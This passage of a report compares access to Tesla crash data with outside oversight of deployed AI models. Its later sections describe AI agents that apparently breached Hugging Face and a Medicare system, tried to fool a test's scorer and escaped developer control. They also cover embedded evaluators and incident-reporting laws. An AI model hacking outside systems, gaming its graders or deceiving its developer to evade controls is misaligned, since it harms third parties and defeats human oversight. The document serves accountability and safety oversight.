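The product can also change while its name stays the same. What a user calls "the model" includes its weights, the developer's standing instructions, the tools it can use, the filters around it and the software that runs it, and a change to any of these can alter how it behaves. During the sycophancy episode of April 2025, "GPT-4o" referred to three different configurations within a week, so a complaint that it flattered someone is of little use to an engineer unless it includes the date and time.

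In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked to. The researchers could compare the two because OpenAI let programmers choose a dated version, an option ChatGPT's ordinary users didn't have.

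A model's answers can get worse even when nobody intends a change. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude degraded some of its replies. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had not changed the model itself, so testing its weights would have found nothing wrong.

Developers can preserve more of the evidence by recording the whole configuration with each conversation and keeping old configurations in working order. This matters more when models are retired. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after families had sued over conversations with it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Investigators could use saved weights to replay a harmful conversation years later, but only if the developer had also kept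 the instructions and filters in use at the time.

### Which lessons survive a new version

Failure rates transfer badly from one version to the next, but other lessons transfer better. Findings about people are probably the most durable, because software updates don't change the driver. NHTSA found drivers reacting late or not at all with every generation of Autopilot hardware, so there is good reason to expect inattention with version 15 too. Tesla has kept adjusting its response to inattention. According to the release notes, its camera can now monitor drivers' attention more often when they wear hats and sunglasses, which was a known gap, but monitoring is less strict for drivers who choose the faster driving profiles.

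Descriptions of particular failures also remain useful when the system changes. Tesla could run the video from the nine visibility crashes through each new version to see whether that version would detect the vehicle ahead or warn the driver sooner. Developers of AI models can do the same with conversations and agent records, and OpenAI now builds some of its tests from its own incidents. Companies can run such tests without keeping the old version in service, so they face less of a conflict between fixing a fault and studying it.

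Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it looks, however. A network trained on the nine videos might handle those nine scenes and fail in the tenth, so the developer should keep some incidents out of training and use them only for testing. Even then, the tests cover only failures that someone has already noticed, and a new version may introduce new ones. An AI model may also recognise a replayed incident as a test.

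A new model can learn from its predecessor without anyone deciding that it should. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses "iterative deployment" in an unusual sense, to mean a loop in which each model learns from the outputs of the one before. People use a model, post the answers they like on the web and discard the rest. The developer then trains the next model on text collected from the web, including those answers.

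The paper shows mathematically that this selection acts as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model π writes an answer *y* to a prompt *x* and receives a reward *R*. A basic method called REINFORCE then adjusts the model in the direction

*R* × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

which makes the answer more likely in proportion to its reward. Now let *R* be 1 for an answer that people keep and 0 for one they discard. The discarded answers contribute nothing, and what remains for the kept answers is ∇ log π(*y* | *x*), the same direction as ordinary training on those answers. Whoever selects the text is in effect setting the reward, even if they only wanted to share a good recipe. Answers from earlier models fit the same equation once each has a weight for how likely the current model would be to write it.

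The researchers tested the loop on a small model with 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 tasks from each of three kinds of planning puzzle, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked each answer and kept the correct ones. If a task had several correct answers, the researchers trained the next model on the one with the shortest plan. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many block puzzles as at the start and five times as many puzzles about planetary rovers. It also found longer plans for the block puzzles, many with up to 35 steps, while the first model's plans mostly had up to 20.

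The experiment shows that selection alone can strongly change what later models do, at least on the tasks they practised. Corrêa and colleagues argue from the mathematics that selection could also undermine safety, but they did not test this. Their program selected for correctness, as they intended. People on the web may select for other things, such as answers that flatter them or help them get around a rule, and the next model could learn those preferences, contrary to the aims of its safety training. GPT-4o's sycophantic update came partly from thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had chosen to use and could remove, whereas a preference learned from millions of web pages would be harder to find and undo.

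This also makes the break between versions less clean. A developer can withdraw a faulty model, but the text it wrote stays on the web and may help to train its successors. To find out how much this matters, a developer could train a small model twice, once with text from the previous model and once without, and compare the results on its safety tests. The comparison would be limited by how well the developer could recognise the old model's text, which people often edit before posting.

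## Who holds the driving data and what outsiders can obtain

Comparing two versions of a car's software, or finding out why a car crashed, requires records of what the software did. After a Tesla crash, these records are in the car and on Tesla's servers. Tesla can usually read both. Everyone else needs legal authority, Tesla's help, or an expert who can take the car's computers apart.

### What a Tesla records

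| Record | What it contains | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking, seat-belt use and similar readings for a few seconds around a crash | In the car |
| Driving logs | Whether Autopilot was on, whether the driver steered or braked, and many other readings | On a memory card inside the car's computer, and partly on Tesla's servers |
| Video | What the cameras saw | In the car, and on Tesla's servers if the car sent it |
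| Collision snapshot | Video, sensor readings and Autopilot data from a crash, in one package | In the Autopilot computer, then on Tesla's servers |

Crash investigators can read an event data recorder with commercially available equipment, but it does not show what the software detected or planned; the driving logs show more. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who has examined similar crashes, says that people suing Tesla often obtain the data that the car sent to the company after the crash. The memory card behind the dashboard holds more data, which can go back to the day the owner bought the car. This data is in Tesla's own format, and Koopman calls extracting it "super painful".

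The collision snapshot is the best evidence of why the software acted as it did. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Tesla handles it. The car's computer packages and compresses the crash data and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's system unpacks the files, spreads them across its servers and indexes them by trip and by the Autopilot computer's identity number. Engineers can then make an "augmented video", which shows the camera footage together with what the software had detected and where it planned to go. Once Tesla confirms it has the package, the car marks its own copy for deletion, so Tesla may then have the only copy that is easy to find.

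### What each outsider can obtain

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the contents of an event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. Other people need the owner's consent or a court's permission, with exceptions that include federal safety investigations and anonymised research. The act does not cover the other three records. An owner can get those by asking Tesla or having an expert examine the car. There may be little time for an examination, because insurers often sell badly damaged cars for parts. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who spoke alongside Koopman, advises owners to make their insurer hold the car until they know what happened. In some of his cases, the parts had ended up all over North America.

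Police can seize a car's computers with a warrant and demand records from Tesla, but they may still need Tesla's help to read the computers' data. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the company to hand over its records and penalise it for refusing. Court orders help only people who sue, and if they settle, the public may never see the records. Tesla had settled at least four such cases before trial by August 2025, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post investigation, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

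NHTSA can obtain a manufacturer's internal data through information requests, but federal law prevents it from publishing confidential business information. The NTSB can also demand evidence and publishes much of what it finds, as it did after the Katy crash, but it investigates only a small share of crashes.

Independent researchers cannot compel a carmaker to give them data. They can use the crash reports that NHTSA publishes, or request the agency's files under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if it refuses.

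### The reports that companies must file

The Standing General Order is the main source of public data on these crashes. Its current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash

- killed someone;
- sent someone to hospital for treatment;
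- involved a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user; or
- set off an airbag in any of the vehicles.

Companies must file the report within five calendar days of receiving notice of the crash. Under the previous version, they had to report deaths, hospital cases and collisions with vulnerable road users within one day and update the report within ten, according to NHTSA's supporting statement for the order's renewal. They now have to send an update only if they learn something materially new, and it is due by the 15th of the following month.

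The rules for driverless systems are stricter. Their makers and operators must also report within five days any crash after which a vehicle has to be towed, and must file monthly reports on many minor crashes, including those likely to cause more than $1,000 of damage. A Level 2 car that hits a wall and has to be towed will not appear in the data if no airbag fires and nobody goes to hospital.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but a company may ask to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was within the conditions for which its maker designed the system, and the written account of the crash. The order tells companies in advance that all other fields will be public, so they have no assurance of privacy for those fields. This is legally useful because the Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that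 business information is confidential if its owner normally keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

If a company hides the field showing whether a crash happened on a road the system was built for, researchers cannot see how often people crash while using it on other roads. The written account of a crash can explain what happened, including whether the driver tried to step in.

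Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla's secrecy, reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla has blacked out the written account in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. It puts Tesla's share of the industry's Level 2 reports at about 85%, or nearly 4,000 crashes, so most of the public database contains no description of what happened.

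### The 2026 renewal and the argument over secrecy

Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information in this way, and without it companies don't have to respond. NHTSA last received approval in March 2023, for three years. It requested three more in a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The agency expected about 3,700 initial Level 2 reports a year and estimated that companies would spend about 19,000 hours a year on all their reporting, down from 31,000.

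NHTSA received 14 comments on renewing the order. Most supported renewal and also suggested changes, but the agency adopted none of them. It declined to collect mileage, saying that the order gives early warning of defects and is not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between systems. It refused to add near misses because that would create extra work for companies, and it refused to require independent checks of the reports because those would both add work and delay the reports. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to ask for these changes.

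Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, supported the renewal but objected to the three confidential fields. It accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets, but thinks the facts of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. It also objected that companies have to report a crash only once they receive notice of it. Ford, for example, collected data from cars with BlueCruise to evaluate the system's performance, but had not set up the collection to report crashes. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia after a month, when the NTSB contacted it. Consumer Reports wants any company that can receive such data to be required to look for crashes.

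NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, including the press and unverified claims. That stops a company from ignoring what it has heard but does not require it to search its own data. NHTSA also said that federal law limits what it can release from the confidential fields.

The companies' main argument is that if NHTSA published software versions, rivals could count the crashes on each and learn which changes had worked without paying for the testing. Tesla made this argument in 2025, in The Washington Post's lawsuit against NHTSA for crash records. Written accounts may also contain personal details, or claims that nobody has had time to check by the time the report is due.

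These reasons justify blacking out some sentences, but not blacking out nearly every account. The order requires companies to mark only the specific text that deserves protection, and Tesla's competitors publish their accounts in the same market. Owners can already read the software version on the car's screen, so publishing it would mainly reveal how often cars with each version crash. That could reduce Tesla's sales, but regulators and customers need this information to judge whether an update made the cars safer.

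### Matching federal reports to news stories

Tesla's blacked-out reports still show the city, month, model, road type, speed and time of a crash. Electrek's reporters compare these details with local news. They convert the time to the local time zone, check that the place, vehicle and death agree, and make sure that no other crash that month fits. By 15 October 2026 they had matched reports to nine fatal crashes that police and the press had described as ordinary accidents, without mentioning driver assistance.

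In Clute, Texas, a 23-year-old man died when his Model 3 left the road and hit a pool in a park. Police suspected a medical emergency. According to Tesla's report, driver assistance was on and the car was traveling at 104 mph. In Vineland, New Jersey, a Model Y crossed the median and killed a man in an oncoming car. Electrek compared news coverage with the federal data and noticed that the crash was missing. It appeared in the next monthly release.

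A match does not show that driver assistance caused the crash. The speed in Clute may mean the driver was pressing the accelerator, as in Katy. Electrek infers from some of the manoeuvres that the cars were using FSD, which is plausible and would be easy to confirm if Tesla disclosed the version. Its reporters have asked police for their files, partly to learn whether Tesla gave officers its raw data or only its interpretation. Without the reporters' work, a relative or local investigator would have had little reason to ask about the software.

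### The data from the Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car was travelling at about 62 mph when it hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

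Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a collision snapshot and marked its own copy for deletion, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcripts and takes the plaintiffs' side. The Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, David Riso, asked Tesla for help that May. He testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated what to request in a letter, which left out the snapshot.

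In June, Riso took the car's media computer and its Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a technician there copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later stated under oath that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it.

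Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. When their lawyers asked for the crash data in May 2023, Tesla produced video and logs but no snapshot. Tesla concluded that the car had never sent one, and a year later it told the court that it had no other log data to produce. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what data it contained. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that an update could destroy the evidence. He worked from an exact copy of the computer's memory and within minutes found data marked for deletion and a record that Tesla had received the snapshot.

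Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. It said it had searched its indexes for the ID numbers of the Autopilot computer and the trip, found neither, and reasonably concluded that the data did not exist. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" but had hidden nothing. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberate concealment, and an engineer who managed part of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in its central database. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose and refused to rule against it on that ground, but she ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering the data.

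The consultant's augmented video shows the software detecting a vehicle about 52 metres ahead and a pedestrian at about 35 metres, and planning a path through the parked SUV. With the same reaction time and hard braking as in the earlier 65 mph example, a driver at 62 mph needs about 97 metres to stop. If the car had warned McGee when it detected the vehicle, he would still have hit it at more than 50 mph. The plaintiffs also said the logs showed that the car's radar had picked up the SUV from more than 107 metres away. A warning at that distance might just have given him enough room to stop.

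Smith told the jury that the video helped Tesla because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs relied on the lack of a warning and on Autopilot having operated on that road at all. According to Electrek, the recovered data included a map label marking the area as restricted for Autosteer. The snapshot therefore let both sides argue from what the car had detected, but it did not settle who was to blame.

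In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the award. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the judge should not have let the jury hear about its handling of the data, which it said had nothing to do with the injuries. Koopman thought the jury was more concerned about weak monitoring of drivers, the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads and Tesla's marketing.

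Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed, and the plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026)). On 9 November, Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that Tesla was still urging the court to overturn the verdict and blaming the crash on the driver's recklessness.

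### The 40% reduction in crashes

In January 2017 NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation, which had followed a fatal crash in Williston, Florida. The agency wrote in its closing report that Teslas' crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer. The claim attracted wide publicity, and Musk repeated it, but NHTSA did not publish the numbers of crashes or miles used to calculate the drop.

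Quality Control Systems, a small research company in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017 and sued in June. NHTSA then formally refused, saying disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a judge ruled against the agency, the government released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The company published its analysis in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

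NHTSA counted 86 crashes with airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Tesla installed Autosteer, or 1.33 per million miles, and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, or 0.81 per million, a fall of 39%. To divide the miles correctly, NHTSA needed each car's mileage at installation, but it did not have that number for most cars. Tesla had apparently supplied the last mileage reading before installation and the next one after it, and in many cases one or both were missing.

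| What the data showed about the mileage at installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles counted before | Crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Between two different readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only a later reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| No reading; NHTSA assumed Tesla sold the car with Autosteer | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
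| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

Suppose Tesla recorded a car's mileage at 1,000 miles, installed Autosteer at 7,000 and recorded the mileage again at 9,000. NHTSA counted the first 1,000 miles as "before" and all miles past 9,000 as "after". It dropped the 8,000 miles in between, 6,000 of which the car had driven without Autosteer. The problem was worse in the table's third group, where NHTSA counted 15 crashes before installation but no miles. Leaving out miles raises the calculated crash rate, and NHTSA left out a much larger share of the miles before installation than of the miles after it.

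For the 5,714 cars with an exact mileage, the crash rate rose by 59% after Tesla installed Autosteer, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This does not show that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous, because the group contains only 13% of the cars, and the data leave out any car that its owner scrapped before Tesla could install Autosteer, which would make driving without it look safer. Quality Control Systems also doubted the data, because its statistical model implausibly implied that cars driven further were less likely to crash.

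The second group's missing miles, about 59 million, are enough to undermine the 40% figure because nobody knows how many were driven before installation. For the 14,595 cars in the first two groups, the crash rate falls 41% if all the missing miles are counted as "after" and rises 71% if they are all counted as "before". Splitting them equally leaves the rate almost unchanged.

NHTSA's calculation also covered all miles driven after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on, and had no comparison group of similar Teslas that never received it. By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its assessment "cursory". A Highway Loss Data Institute study of insurance records linked Autopilot to 13% fewer claims for damage to the insured car, but found no significant effect on injury claims.

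### Why outsiders found these errors

NHTSA had the mileage data before it published the 40% figure, and its staff could have noticed that the figure included crashes with no corresponding mileage. But once the agency had announced the result, its staff had little reason to recheck it, and its lawyers spent more than a year trying to withhold the data from someone who would recheck it. Tesla stopped searching for the snapshot when the index returned nothing, while the plaintiffs kept looking because their case depended on it.

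Regulators found other errors themselves, such as the late crash reports that led to NHTSA's audit. They can catch a carmaker's mistakes by comparing its answers with other evidence, but they are less likely to catch their own mistakes.

Both corrections came too late to improve the cars they concerned. The mileage data ended in July 2016, and Tesla introduced new Autopilot hardware that October, more than two years before the public learned of the error. The plaintiffs recovered the Key Largo snapshot ten months after Tesla's Autopilot recall. If NHTSA published each crash's software version and the miles driven on each version, outsiders could check a claimed improvement in a version while people were still driving with it.

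Outsiders may become less able to fall back on recovering data from a wreck. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access to its computers and that he could not extract the same data if such a crash happened now.

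## What outsiders can learn about deployed AI models

After a car crash, investigators can examine the wreck, but a hosted AI model runs on computers its developer controls, and the developer usually has the only full record of what happened. The target of an AI agent's attack may have its own logs, as Hugging Face did, and chatbot users can save their conversations. But neither can usually see the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, or whether the developer's monitors raised an alarm.

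| Record | What it contains | Who else can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Requests, replies and users' ratings | The user |
| Agent logs | Commands the agent ran, and files and websites it opened | The customer running the agent; a target sees only its own side |
| Reasoning traces | Text the model writes for itself while working | Rarely anyone; many products show users a summary |
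| Safety flags | Alerts from monitors, and what staff did about them | Nobody, unless the developer shares them |
| Training records | Training data, rewards and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Nobody, unless the developer shares them |

Some business customers arrange for the developer to keep none of their conversations, which protects their privacy but leaves little to investigate.

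A court can order a developer to disclose records. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers wanted them as evidence of copying, and the order did not give safety researchers or the public access to them.

### What developers publish

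Developers publish system cards (accounts of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards), studies of how people use their products, and reports on incidents. They choose what to include, and a carefully worded summary can be accurate but hide how close a judgement was.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public and a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

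In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public version of the report could not have made that second judgement with much confidence.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

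According to Fortune, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach was 37 pages long and the outside report by METR and Redwood Research was 91. The outside report covers less, because OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July 2026 and excluded the earlier training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI says it hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

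OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises. They raised questions about how the company had put together the data, and it invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the last visit, they received a more complete set of transcripts. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but limited what they could publish. The two sides had agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the terms of their work and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also accepted some of OpenAI's suggestions on emphasis and tone. METR says OpenAI removed nothing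 important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

METR also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, although it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this problem, because it needs no invitation to investigate a crash.

Finding out why agents misbehave would take much longer than six days. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, covering the training and the planned fixes, could take weeks or months.

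### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually test a finished model shortly before release. Such a test would have missed the breach, because the behaviour began during training and the main model involved was an internal prototype. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this case to argue for evaluators who work inside a company and can follow a model throughout its development. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators and give them access like an employee's.

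Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
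| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | OpenAI decides on any request for more access |
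| Publication | No company veto; redactions only in narrow, agreed categories | Redactions of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with colleagues. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR works under an agreement Anthropic chose to make.

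OpenAI's terms fall short of its promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is especially restrictive, because such a model did most of the hacking in July. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal-only model, it could not publish the finding. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of OpenAI's own foundation. Transluce can, however, report which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

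Apollo's main difficulty in assessing OpenAI is talking to OpenAI's staff. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI chooses in advance which employees the evaluators can interview. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the assessments and thinks the choice of evaluators is good, but says the assessments do not meet the September pledge.

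Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied in the same story, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standard for embedded assessments exists yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

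Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to a CNBC story that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

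OpenAI's other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, though on a smaller scale than METR had proposed. Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

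Commercial ties raise doubts about one of Anthropic's evaluators too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and runs a joint business group with it. METR and Transluce take no such payment, but they still need the developer's permission for access.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

A separate METR project, which began before the embedded team arrived, shows how much information can be lost between access and publication. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed Anthropic's researchers, used staff polls and studied data on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8).

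METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but can't check whether they would interpret it the same way.

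Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the risk METR was worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Tesla has no argument this strong for hiding a software version, because a description of a crash doesn't help anyone build a more dangerous car. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor.

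### What the law requires

Some reporting is compulsory. The main duties on frontier developers are:

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large developers of frontier models |
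| What | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and disruption of critical infrastructure | "Critical safety incidents" | Critical safety incidents, on a similar model |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| When | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
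| Does the public see it? | Not routinely | Only an anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | An annual report from the office |

Companies can follow the code of practice voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU act. Under the code, once they learn that their model was involved, they have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

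California's definition is narrow. It covers the theft or misuse of model weights, or the loss of control of a model, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

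Only the rule on deception could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a test's scorer rather than the company. The Medicare intrusion probably fits none of these categories. The EU duty may not apply either, because it covers models on the European market, and a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage in July. Level 2 carmakers, by contrast, must report every crash they learn of that sets off an airbag while the system is on, even if no one thinks the software was at fault.

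OpenAI sent the Medicare warning 29 days after recording the intrusion. A broader duty with a 15-day deadline would have made the warning two weeks earlier, and one with the code's five-day deadline would have made it more than three weeks earlier.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They can redact trade secrets, but must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years. The law protects certain safety staff, but not outside evaluators, from retaliation for warning the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues.

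Illinois has added a law on audits. How much the public learns from the audits will depend on who chooses the auditor and how much the company can redact. Evaluators have had to negotiate the same points with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The EU's AI Office has the closest equivalent to NHTSA's information requests. It can demand documents from a model's provider. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to source code where necessary, and appoint independent experts to help.

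Lawsuits may reveal more than the reports do. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over records that no reporting law covers.

### Studying conversations without reading them

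People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, so a developer can't simply publish its logs. Removing names is not enough, because the details of a story can identify the person telling it. A developer could instead let researchers ask questions about the data and see only the totals.

In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which, roughly, an AI model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and staff see descriptions of the groups but not the conversations. Clio leaves out groups below a minimum size because a very small group could point to one person. The minimum protects privacy but also hides rare failures. If a fault occurs once in a million conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day produces 100 cases a day. An analyst studying one day's data with a minimum group size of 1,000 would not see them as a separate group.

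Differential privacy instead guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect an answer. If a researcher asks how many users had a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, the system adds random noise to the count. The noise is drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any particular answer by a factor of at most *e*^ε. With ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.11, so the answer reveals very little about whether someone is in the data.

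The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 users here. That hardly affects a count of 10,000, but a true count of five could easily come out as 20 or as a negative number. Each additional question also weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. After 20 such questions, the factor could be as high as *e*², or about 7.4. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to measuring how common a frequent failure is than to investigating a single disaster, for which it works poorly.

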